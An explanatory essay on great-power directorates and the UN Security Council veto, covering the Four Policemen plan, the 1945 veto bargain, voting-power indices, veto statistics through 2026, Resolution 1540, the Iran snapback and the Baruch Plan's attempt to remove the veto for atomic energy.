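By the time Roosevelt met Joseph Stalin at Tehran in November 1943, the plan had three levels, which the Office of the Historian's *Bohlen Minutes* set out. About 35 countries would meet from time to time to discuss problems and make recommendations. An executive committee would deal with food, health, economic matters and other non-military questions. Its ten members would be the four powers, two more European states, one British dominion, and one country each from South America, the Near East and the Far East. Those four powers, the Four Policemen, would handle any threat to peace alone. For a small threat they would close a country's borders and impose an embargo, and for a serious one they would send an ultimatum, followed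 by bombing and possibly invasion.

Roosevelt's example was Italy's attack on Ethiopia in 1935. He said he had begged France to close the Suez Canal to Italian troopships, and that the French had referred the matter to the League, which argued and did nothing. This was unfair to the League, whose members did impose economic sanctions on Italy, though they left out oil and kept the canal open. They held back largely because Britain and France did not want a war with Mussolini, and four policemen with the same reluctance would also have left the canal open.

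Stalin objected that the small nations of Europe would dislike the plan and that a European state would resent China having the right to coerce it. He also doubted that China would be very powerful after the war, and suggested regional committees instead. Roosevelt acknowledged that China was weak at the time but said he was thinking of the future of a nation of 400 million people. Roosevelt also thought that Congress would not accept the executive committee's decisions as binding. In a European crisis, he expected to send only planes and ships and leave the land fighting to Britain and the Soviet Union.

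The Tehran plan also made no provision for an attack by one of the policemen. American planners mostly assumed this would not happen, and in a draft published by the Office of the Historian they based the whole organisation on a pledge by the four major powers.

American officials had meanwhile been moving towards a universal body. A draft four-power declaration from 1943, also in the Office of the Historian collection, called for an organisation based on the sovereign equality of all nations and open to large and small ones. In June 1944, *Statement to the Press by President Roosevelt* described a fully representative body that would elect a council each year, with the four major nations and a "suitable number" of others on it. The four would keep their places but share the council with elected members, and Roosevelt no longer talked of disarming France.

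The list kept growing at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington, where the great powers drafted an outline of the UN later that year. The negotiators agreed on a council of eleven members, with permanent seats for the four and, "in due course", for France. Roosevelt also wanted one for Brazil, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. The British and Soviet delegations opposed it, and the American minutes in the Office of the Historian collection show that the United States dropped the idea. Governments settled the remaining terms, including the veto, in 1945.

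### De Gaulle's memorandum of 1958

France had a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, but by the 1950s the Western powers made their most important military decisions elsewhere. In July 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear weapons information with Britain, which had its own bomb, but not with France, which was still without one. American forces landed in Lebanon the same month, and a crisis over islands off Taiwan followed in August. France could be drawn into a war over either without being consulted.

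Charles de Gaulle, who had returned to power in June, sent the American president and the British prime minister his *Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower* (1958) on 17 September, asking for reform of NATO. He wanted the United States, Britain and France to form an organisation that would decide jointly on world problems, including the use of nuclear weapons. This would have given France a veto over the use of American nuclear weapons, although it had not yet tested one of its own. His critics soon called the proposed organisation a "directorate", though *De Gaulle's NATO Policy in Perspective* (1967) points out that he did not use the word himself.

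President Eisenhower replied in October that the other allies must not think that decisions affecting their vital interests were being made without them. West Germany and Italy were the most likely to think so. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, was especially angry because he had stayed at de Gaulle's country house only days before the memorandum went out, and de Gaulle had not mentioned it.

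The Americans held talks among the three governments in Washington, but Dillon wrote in *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower* (1959) that they were "unwilling or unable" to meet de Gaulle's requests in full. In August 1960, after France had tested a nuclear bomb, de Gaulle was still proposing a meeting of the three leaders (*Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower*). In 1966 he took French forces out of NATO's integrated command.

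That December the remaining allies set up a Nuclear Planning Group, where governments could discuss how NATO would use nuclear weapons, although the final decision stayed with the states that owned them. The group started with seven seats. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy held permanent seats, and the smaller allies took turns in the other three. The rotation ended in 1979, when every ally that wanted a permanent seat could have one.

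### Where to draw the line

Brazil just missed the top group in 1907, 1926 and 1944, as did Poland in 1926 and France in 1958. States this close to the top object hardest because they can see that a near equal was included. Sweden, by contrast, had no hope of a permanent seat, and in 1926 it offered to give up its elected one to end the quarrel. States near the top can also do more damage if disappointed. Brazil could block Germany, and France could take its forces out of NATO's command.

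A government's attitude to a directorate depends on what it might lose to the directorate as well as on how narrowly it missed a seat. Belgium, which was weaker than Poland, welcomed Mussolini's proposal and asked only to join talks that affected its own interests. Britain and Italy had guaranteed Belgium's border with Germany at Locarno, but Poland had no similar guarantee.

Giving a seat to the excluded state with the strongest claim lets the next state make the same complaint and cite the new seat as a precedent. De Gaulle's plan would have given France a seat and left West Germany and Italy with that complaint. The League managed the problem for a time by adding elected seats, which enlarged the Council, and by letting some members stand for re-election. Elections to the world court worked better because no government had to accept a document that ranked it below others.

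A limit on membership is easiest to defend when a wide gap separates the last member from the first outsider. In 1958 nuclear weapons seemed to provide such a gap, since a state either had one or did not, but a state could close it by building a bomb, much as Barbosa had feared. The French case only partly supports his fear, because France had planned its first test before de Gaulle wrote his memorandum, and the test did not get France the directorate.

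A recent plan reportedly based membership partly on population. Defense One reported in *‘Make Europe Great Again’ and more from a longer version* (2025) that it had reviewed an unpublished version of the US National Security Strategy proposing a "Core 5" of the United States, China, Russia, India and Japan. The five would hold regular summits on set themes, beginning with security in the Middle East. Unlike members of the G7, they would not have to be rich or democratic. The White House denied that any version existed other than the published one, so the proposal may never have been official policy. All five countries have more than 100 million people, but so do about eleven others, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh, which each have more than Russia. Britain and France, which have permanent seats on the UN Security Council, would also be left out.

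## The veto in the UN Security Council

When the Dumbarton Oaks talks ended in October 1944, the great powers had agreed on who would sit permanently on the new Security Council but not on how it would vote. They disagreed mainly about disputes that involved a permanent member. The Soviet Union wanted every decision to require the consent of all permanent members, including any involved in the dispute. Britain and the United States thought a party to a dispute should not vote on it.

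### The bargain of 1945

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on a compromise at Yalta in February 1945. Each permanent member could veto any decision of substance, including sanctions or force against itself, but it would have to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes. Any seven of the eleven members could decide procedural questions. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), supporters considered this better than the League's unanimity rule because only the five permanent members could now block a decision on their own.

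Other governments could object to the veto at San Francisco, where fifty states met from April to June 1945 to write the Charter. The smaller ones sent the sponsoring powers 23 questions about what the veto would cover. The reply took more than two weeks, largely because the Soviet Union wanted a veto even over which disputes the Council could discuss. Stalin dropped that demand in early June, after the American envoy Harry Hopkins raised it with him in Moscow.

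In their joint statement of 7 June, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China promised that no single member could prevent a discussion. They kept the veto over every later step, because even an investigation might start a chain of events that led to military action. The permanent members would have to do most of any fighting, and the four governments argued that nobody could expect them to accept that duty under a decision they had opposed.

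Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, accepted the veto for military action but not for mediation. He thought the Dumbarton Oaks plan put power in too few hands, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Founding of the UN*. A cable from Australia's Department of External Affairs (1945) lists the amendments he wanted, including one to limit the veto to enforcement and another to stop a single great power from blocking changes to the Charter.

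The amendment on peaceful settlement lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 delegations abstaining and five absent. In *Evatt to Chifley*, Evatt (1945) told the acting prime minister that the vote was remarkable evidence of general approval for Australia's view. He overstated the support, though only 20 of the 50 delegations had voted with the great powers. In an earlier cable, also titled *Evatt to Chifley*, he had predicted that most countries would give way under great pressure and hope for improvement later. Several Latin American governments, which had abstained and so let the voting article pass, later resented the suggestion that anyone had pressured them.

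Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation told the objectors that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy of the draft. The threat was believable because the US Senate had kept the country out of the League of Nations. The great powers would almost certainly have refused to join without a veto over the use of force. It is less clear that they would have refused without one over mediation, and Stalin's retreat suggests that some of their terms were negotiable.

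### How the Council votes

The Council has had fifteen members since 1965. The General Assembly elects ten of them for two-year terms, five each year. Under Article 27 of the Charter, any nine votes can decide a procedural matter, such as the agenda. In September 2026 China and Russia opposed a briefing on sanctions against Iran, but the Council adopted the agenda by 11 votes to 2, according to Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’* (2026). If members disagree about whether a matter is procedural, a permanent member can use its veto on that question and then on the draft itself. *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015), a British government note, calls this the "double veto".

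Every other decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. If a draft gets fewer than nine, a permanent member's "no" does not count as a veto, because the draft would have failed anyway. This happened in October 2026, when Russia proposed extending the UN mission in Western Sahara for a year. Only three members voted in favour, the United States voted against and eleven members abstained, as Arab News' *Russia, US veto rival UN Western Sahara resolutions* (2026) reports.

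Article 27 refers to the "concurring votes of the permanent members", which taken literally would let a permanent member block a decision by abstaining. From 1946 the Council did not count abstentions as vetoes, and the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971. Absence does not block a decision either. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council in June 1950 over who held China's seat, so it could not veto the resolutions that sent help to South Korea. A permanent member can therefore abstain or stay away to let through a decision that it would be embarrassed to support.

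When a draft resolution fails, usually nothing changes. But the Council creates many missions and expert panels for a fixed period, and these close unless it renews them. On the day Russia's proposal failed, Russia vetoed an American draft supporting Morocco's claim to Western Sahara. With neither text adopted, the mandate of the UN mission there ran out at midnight on 31 October, after 35 years, according to UA.News' *UN mission in Western Sahara ceases operations after Russia’s veto* (2026). Russia and the United States had both wanted some UN presence to continue for a time.

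Article 27 also contains the duty to abstain that the three leaders agreed at Yalta. Members obeyed this rule eight times between 1946 and 1951. Security Council Report cites the legal scholar Enrico Milano, who counted 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. Argentina obeyed the rule in 1960, a rare later case, when it did not vote on Israel's seizure of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann on Argentine soil.

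The rule is easy to avoid because it does not cover sanctions or force, and a member can argue that the matter is a "situation" and not a "dispute". No Council member invoked it when Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the planned referendum in Crimea in March 2014. The other four permanent members may have stayed silent because the same objection could later keep them from voting. Since 2022 several elected members have begun to complain about breaches of the rule, but none of the five permanent members has an interest in enforcing it.

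### Measuring voting power

The veto is an extreme form of weighted voting. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) restates the Council's rule without using the word "veto". In its version, each permanent member has seven votes, each elected member has one, and a decision requires 39 of the 45 votes. Without one permanent member's votes, the other fourteen members have only 38.

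Many other sets of weights would produce the same results, so the seven-to-one ratio does not measure relative power. Power indices are based on how often a member's vote changes the outcome. In the Shapley-Shubik index, members join the supporters of a draft one at a time, in random order. The member who gives the draft enough votes to pass is pivotal, and a member's index is the share of possible orders in which it is pivotal.

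An elected member is pivotal only if it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected ones. There are 84 ways to choose those three. The eight earlier members can arrive in 8! different orders (8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1) and the six later ones in 6! orders, out of 15! orders for the whole Council:

84 × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.0019, or 0.19%

The ten elected members together have about 1.9%. The five permanent members share the rest equally, which gives each of them about 19.6%.

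The Banzhaf index does not depend on the order. It counts the combinations of other members' votes in which a member could change the result by changing its own vote. For an elected member there are again 84, since all five permanent members and exactly three other elected ones must be in favour. For a permanent member there are 848, since the other four permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones must be in favour. The total is 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080. An elected member has 84/5,080 of the power, or about 1.7%, and a permanent member has 848/5,080, or about 16.7%.

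| Index | Elected member | Permanent member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.19% | 19.6% | about 105 to 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1.7% | 16.7% | about 10 to 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 4.4% | 11.1% | 2.5 to 1 |

The first two indices differ mainly in how much weight they give to a lone holdout. The Shapley-Shubik index considers members in random order, so each of the fifteen comes last one time in fifteen. A permanent member that comes last is always pivotal, because the other fourteen cannot pass the draft without it. This case accounts for 6.7 percentage points of a permanent member's 19.6% share of power. The Banzhaf index counts it as just one of the 848 combinations in which a permanent member is pivotal. The case adds nothing to an elected member's score under either index, because a draft with fourteen other supporters passes without that member's vote.

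The two indices also fit different assumptions about how governments vote. The Banzhaf index treats each vote as an independent coin toss, which would mean that only 2.6% of drafts pass. The Shapley-Shubik index fits members whose support rises and falls together, because a good draft appeals to most of them and a bad one to few. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) describes the Banzhaf index as a measure of influence over the outcome and the Shapley-Shubik index as one of power over a prize that the winners divide.

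The third row of the table is from a comparison in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026). The Deegan-Packel index counts only winning groups that would lose if any member left. In the Security Council, these groups consist of the five permanent members and exactly four elected ones. Because all nine are needed, the index divides the credit equally among them, which makes an elected member look much stronger.

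The 1965 enlargement raised the number of elected members from six to ten and the required votes from seven to nine. Whether this helped the elected members depends on the power index used. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) concludes from the Banzhaf index that they gained power, with each member's share rising from 1.6% to 1.7%. On the Shapley-Shubik index, each elected member's share fell from 0.22% to 0.19%, although their combined share rose from 1.3% to 1.9%.

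The indices give every permanent member the same score, although France and Britain have not used the veto since 1989 and Russia has used it dozens of times. They also ignore alliances. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) recalculated the Banzhaf index on the assumption that two elected members would never vote for the same draft. Those two lost power, and the other elected members gained some. The 178 UN members outside the Council score zero, although they have to obey its decisions. The indices count only votes, so they cannot show the effect of a threat.

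### Eighty years of vetoes

Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments from 1946 to the end of 2025. Two were cast in private meetings, and the official record does not show who cast them. Another 60 blocked countries from joining the UN, according to *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025). The Soviet Union cast 51 of those, mostly before 1962, partly in response to Western efforts to keep its Eastern European allies out.

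| Permanent member | Vetoes to end of 2025 | Without membership applications | January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 155 | 104 | 3 |
| United States | 94 | 87 | 0 |
| Britain | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 21 | 19 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Until 1970 the United States never used its veto, because it could usually rely on a friendly majority to defeat a draft. As former colonies joined the UN, that majority disappeared. The United States then used the veto more than any other member, most often to protect Israel. With Britain and France, it also vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. The Council imposed only two sets of sanctions during the Cold War, on Southern Rhodesia and South Africa.

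Vetoes blocked only ten draft resolutions in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade, but the number later rose. There were 36 vetoes between 1990 and 2014 and 47 in the following ten years. Between 2000 and September 2025, 19 of the drafts that failed concerned the Middle East and the Palestinian question, and the United States vetoed 17 of them. Russia vetoed 18 drafts on the war in Syria, ten of them jointly with China.

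Permanent members have repeatedly used the veto to protect their own military action. The Soviet Union did so over Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, the United States over Grenada and Panama, and Russia over Ukraine. The sponsors' 1945 argument for the veto has some force in these cases, since the Council could not have stopped the invasions without risking a war between great powers. The argument is weaker for many other vetoes, such as Russia's veto of aid deliveries to Syrian civilians and the United States' veto of a ceasefire in Gaza, because those measures would not have required either country to fight.

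The official totals also leave out drafts that their sponsors weakened or abandoned under threat of a veto, which diplomats call the "pocket veto". In spring 2026, Bahrain proposed letting states use "all necessary means", including military force, to keep the Strait of Hormuz open during the war with Iran. China, France and Russia objected to the use of force. The sponsors first limited the text to defensive action and then removed the authorisation, according to Millennium Post's *Russia, China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening Hormuz*. Russia and China still vetoed the resolution on 7 April.

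The veto covers appointments too. The Council must recommend a new Secretary-General to the Assembly before António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. In the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, the leading candidate, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, had 11 votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her, according to Khaleej Times' *UN chief race* (2026).

The bargain has worked as a way of keeping the strongest states in the UN. None of the five permanent members has left, while Japan, Germany and Italy all left the League of Nations despite their permanent seats on its Council. The veto cannot be the whole reason, since those three had a veto in the League too. They left because they wanted to overturn the settlement of the First World War by force, whereas the permanent members of 1945 had won the Second and mostly liked its results.

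### Taking the matter to the Assembly

In 1950 the Soviet Union returned to the Council and could again veto resolutions on Korea. The United States and its allies turned to the General Assembly, where they had a large majority. On 3 November the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5. Under the resolution, if a veto stops the Council from dealing with a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter and recommend collective measures, including force. If the Assembly is not already sitting, it can meet within 24 hours. The Council can also refer a matter to the Assembly by a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto.

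In October 1956, Britain and France vetoed an American draft resolution on the fighting at Suez, where they were about to join Israel's attack on Egypt. The next day the Council voted 7 to 2, with Britain and France against, to call an emergency session of the General Assembly. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the first armed UN peacekeeping force, and British and French troops left Egypt by the end of the year. In the same weeks, another emergency session told the Soviet Union to leave Hungary, but Soviet troops stayed. The Assembly's votes were similar in both cases, but over Suez the United States was also threatening the British currency.

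The Assembly can only recommend, and it has recommended force only once, in support of the action already under way in Korea. It has been more useful when it asked for something that willing governments could do without the offending state's cooperation. In November 2022, during the emergency session on Ukraine, it recommended a register of war damage, and the Council of Europe set one up six months later. The Assembly has also created bodies without invoking Uniting for Peace, such as the office it set up in 2016 to collect evidence of crimes in Syria.

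Another response has been to make using the veto more embarrassing. On 26 April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted a proposal led by Liechtenstein. The Assembly's president must now call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session is already covering the subject. The states that cast the veto go to the top of the list of speakers. They do not have to explain the veto, but all of them had chosen to speak up to the end of 2025.

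Eighty-three states sponsored the rule, including the United States, Britain and France. Britain and France gave up little by supporting it, since neither had cast a veto for more than thirty years. The General Assembly's debates on vetoes have become routine. On 1 October 2026 it discussed a veto on monitoring sanctions against Iran (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). In November it discussed Russia's veto on Western Sahara, where the French ambassador said that using the veto requires restraint and discernment (Le Site Info, *Sahara marocain*, 2026).

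There is little sign that having to speak about a veto deters members from casting one. From the time the rule took effect to September 2025, vetoes blocked 17 drafts and three amendments. The main users of the veto have not made voluntary promises to limit it either. A code of conduct against blocking action on mass atrocities has the support of 130 UN members, but France and Britain are the only permanent members among them.

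### Resolution 1540

The Council is most powerful when its five permanent members agree, because all UN members have promised in Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. On 28 April 2004 all fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 1540, which imposed new duties with no end date on the UN's 191 members. Each state must refuse support to terrorists, smugglers and other private groups that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, make such activity a crime, secure sensitive materials, and control its borders and exports.

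President George W. Bush had asked for such a resolution in September 2003, and the five permanent members negotiated for months before showing a draft to the ten elected members. Their case became more urgent early in 2004, when the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted passing nuclear technology to other countries. Khan's network had bought parts and shipped them through several states with weak export laws. Existing treaties dealt mainly with the actions of governments, and a new treaty would have taken years and would not have bound states that refused to join.

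Critics objected that the Council was legislating. States normally accept general rules by signing a treaty, and the Council's binding orders had mostly dealt with particular crises, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The only close precedent was a 2001 resolution on terrorist financing. At an open debate six days before the vote, India, which had nuclear weapons but no Council seat, argued that the Charter gave the Council no power to make treaties for everyone else. Pakistan, then an elected member, doubted that a body whose five permanent members all kept nuclear weapons should police other states' arsenals, but Pakistan voted for the final text after the sponsors revised it during the talks.

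Supporters replied that every UN member had already consented by accepting Article 25 when it joined. This is a strong legal argument, but it would let the Council make rules on any subject it called a threat to peace. The more persuasive argument is that this resolution's sponsors held a public debate, left each government to write its own laws, and addressed a danger that hardly any state wanted to defend. Besides Pakistan, six of the elected members that voted for it were developing countries from Africa, Latin America and Asia, so support extended beyond the great powers and their allies.

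States had six months to report on what they had done. About 130 had sent a first report by the spring of 2006, and about 185 of the UN's 193 members had by 2022. North Korea has never sent one. Most of the other latecomers were poor countries with few officials to spare and no weapons industry to control.

A report shows only that a government has described its laws, and the committee that receives it cannot punish anyone. India and Pakistan provide better evidence that the resolution changed behaviour. Both had objected to the Council's method, but neither treated the resolution as void. Pakistan passed an export control act in 2004, and India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005. They also had other motives, since Pakistan needed to repair the damage from the Khan affair and India was seeking nuclear trade with the United States.

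### The Iran snapback

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Ordinarily this would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

In Resolution 2231, the Council prevented a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions on Iran. Any state taking part in the nuclear deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted, an arrangement known as "snapback". Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution. Russia and China accepted this in advance as a concession to secure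 the deal, and the arrangement was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

The United States tried to use the snapback mechanism in August 2020, two years after it had left the Iran nuclear deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members did not support the attempt, mostly on the ground that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal when they sent their own notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted for it and nine against, so it failed without a veto. If nine members had supported it, a Western veto would have had the same result. The sanctions came back on 27 September.

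Russia and China refused to recognise the outcome. They called the notice invalid and argued that the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired that October. A year later, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), the Council still had not agreed on a chair for its Iran sanctions committee, and Russia and China had rejected eight people the UN Secretariat proposed for the expert panel. An American draft to extend the panel's mandate received 11 votes in favour on 17 September 2026, but Russia and China vetoed it.

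The reversed default had restored the legal obligations, but appointing people to monitor compliance required new decisions, which could still be vetoed. Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member. France has said it will look for other ways to enforce them, and one possibility, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026), is a monitoring team run by a few Western states. Several governments set up a similar team for North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN's own panel in 2024. Meanwhile, the nuclear agency's inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium since the strikes of June 2025.

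A more complete design would also have ensured that the committee got a chair and an expert panel even if the Council failed to agree on them, for instance by letting the Secretary-General appoint them. Even then, Resolution 2231 could not have made Russia and China enforce sanctions they considered illegal.

### Why the Council still has fifteen members

The Council has grown only once. By 1963 decolonisation had more than doubled the UN's membership, and the Assembly voted by 97 to 11 to add four elected seats. Among the permanent members, only China, which the government in Taiwan then represented, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five nevertheless ratified the change by August 1965. They lost little, since the number of vetoes stayed the same, and opposing the change would have offended dozens of new states whose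 support they wanted.

An amendment to the Charter needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Australia had tried to make amendment easier in 1945. A year later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected any amendment and called the unanimity of the five the backbone of the UN, according to a cable from the Australian delegation to the United Nations. Abolishing the veto would therefore require the consent of all five, which no government expects to get.

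Other states share the blame with the five permanent members for the lack of new seats, because they have never agreed on who should get them. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan support one another's claims to permanent seats. Italy, Pakistan, Mexico and South Korea are among the countries that oppose new permanent members, and several of them have a neighbour or rival among the four candidates. These opponents would prefer more elected seats, some with longer terms or the chance of re-election, much like those the League created in 1926. African governments want at least two permanent seats, with the veto for as long as any other member has it.

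These groups came closest to a vote in 2005. The four candidates proposed a Council of 25 with six new permanent members, who would not use a veto for at least fifteen years. The African Union insisted that new permanent members have the veto immediately. The two sides could not merge their plans, neither had the support of two thirds of the Assembly on its own, and neither put its text to a vote. Formal negotiations among all members began in 2009 and have not produced an agreed draft.

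The African position that new permanent members should have a veto is consistent, since permanent seats without one would create another rank below the five. But more vetoes would make decisions harder to reach. If each veto holder were independently 90% likely to accept a proposal, the chance that all would agree would fall from 59% with five holders to 31% with eleven. Adding only elected seats, as in 1965, would avoid this but would not satisfy the countries that want permanent ones. In 2024 world leaders promised to intensify efforts to agree on the future of the veto, including possible limits on its use. They set no deadline, so the Council keeps its 1965 structure unless states agree to change it.

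## The Baruch Plan and the attempt to remove the veto for atomic energy

Almost none of the delegates who agreed on the veto at San Francisco in June 1945 knew about the atomic bomb, which the United States first tested about three weeks after they signed the UN Charter. A year later the American government asked the other great powers to give up the veto for atomic energy alone. In return it offered to give up its bombs, but only after an international control system was working.

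### A commission under the Council

In December 1945, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow and proposed a UN Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946 and asked it for specific proposals on sharing basic science, limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, and protecting compliant states against violations by others. The Commission was to work in stages, each building the confidence needed for the next.

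Every member of the Security Council had a seat on the Commission, as did Canada, a partner in the wartime bomb project, even when it was not on the Council. This made twelve members in 1946. The Soviet Union had insisted that the Commission report to the Council rather than the Assembly. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the Soviet government thought the Americans and their allies dominated the Council and had an even stronger hold on the Assembly. The Commission could only make recommendations, and governments would have to ratify a treaty to create any control system.

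### An authority to own the dangerous work

To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee handed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. They finished the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March 1946, after seven weeks of almost full-time study.

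*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected a simple ban on atomic weapons as unrealistic and argued that a ban backed only by inspectors would fail. Bombs and power stations need the same uranium and much of the same equipment, so an inspector at a national mine or reactor would have to work out what its owners intended. The report proposed forbidding governments and companies to run such facilities. An inspector who found a uranium mine that did not belong to the international agency would then know at once that something was wrong.

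Their Atomic Development Authority would therefore own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate the plants that produced bomb material. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, because it had to know more than any government to recognise new dangers. Under licence, countries could still run research reactors, make radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and eventually generate power.

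This division depended on keeping safe activities separate from dangerous ones. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in other isotopes, making it useless for bombs unless someone removed those isotopes in a large and difficult operation. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and it never became a reliable safeguard. The consultants did expect that which activities counted as safe would change, and wanted the Authority to keep revising the classification.

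The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no state would gain a decisive lead if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory. It left later negotiators to decide how the Authority would answer to the UN and to individual governments, so there was no agreed voting rule for a body that would have a monopoly on a dangerous industry.

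The United States would hand over its knowledge and its plants gradually. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts needed for the first UN discussions might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by a year. Information on how to build the bomb would come last, and the committee set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. A passage reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that the American monopoly was bound to disappear and that international control would only speed this up.

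### Punishment without a veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of their proposal. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the Commission on 14 June, kept the international authority but added a system of punishment.

The consultants had relied mainly on openness and early warning, but Baruch wanted governments to fix penalties in advance for five offences: possessing or using a bomb illegally, possessing or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. He told the delegates that in the Security Council "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," adding that he meant only agreements on atomic energy.

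Baruch opposed the veto because he thought a violation would leave too little time for a long debate about what to do. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but a country that seized an Authority plant could have one within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Baruch's proposal would have undone part of the Yalta compromise on the veto, but he did not say in his speech which body would order punishment or by what majority.

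Baruch offered to end American bomb production, dispose of existing bombs as the treaty required, and give the Authority full information, but only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place. The United States would also have to approve the treaty under its constitution, which gave the Senate a chance to reject it. Delegates received the speech warmly in public, but according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, many privately criticised the veto clause as unrealistic.

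### Gromyko's reply

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order of Baruch's plan by proposing an immediate ban on making and using atomic weapons (Gromyko, 1946, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*). According to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, countries that signed would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws with severe penalties within six. The veto would remain in the Security Council, and two committees under the Council would arrange the exchange of scientific information and see that states kept the agreement.

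Under the Soviet proposal, the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would have destroyed them within three months in exchange for promises it had no reliable way to check. Historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite believe the Soviet government made the proposal mainly for propaganda and did not expect the Americans to accept.

However, the Soviet position shifted. On 31 July Gromyko told a closed committee that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, correcting the impression that he would leave punishment to each country's own courts. He still thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. By 14 February 1947 he was willing to let the inspection body take some decisions by majority vote, as the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) records, but he would not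 give up the veto over sanctions.

In the same speech Gromyko argued that if governments could ban poison gas and germ warfare by treaty, they could ban atomic weapons too. The precedent gave his argument little support, because the 1925 gas treaty prohibited using the weapons but let states make and store them, and it provided no inspectors.

### Would removing the veto have mattered?

The Americans argued that a government accused of breaking the treaty should not be able to veto its own punishment. Baruch also wanted assurance that, once the United States gave up its strongest weapon, the Soviet Union could not secretly build bombs and then veto any response.

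Gromyko replied that nobody opposed punishing violators, but that Article 27 of the Charter already set out how the Council should decide on sanctions. He thought an exception would assume that the great powers were likely to cheat, and would undermine the UN. The Soviets also feared, more practically, that Americans and their friends would run the Authority. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that any controlling organisation would probably be American in reality.

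The Commission's vote that December showed that this fear was reasonable. Baruch's plan would have taken a veto from both the United States and the Soviet Union, but only the Soviet Union needed one. Nine of the eleven Security Council members supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. If the members had split the same way over punishing the Soviet Union, the United States could have lost two supporters and still had the seven votes it needed. To punish the United States, the Soviet Union would have needed five of the eight countries that had voted with the Americans.

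Some prominent Americans thought the clause was pointless. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would collapse and a veto would make little difference. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that the other signatories would be free to respond to a violation, even by going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe agree and call the veto "strategically irrelevant".

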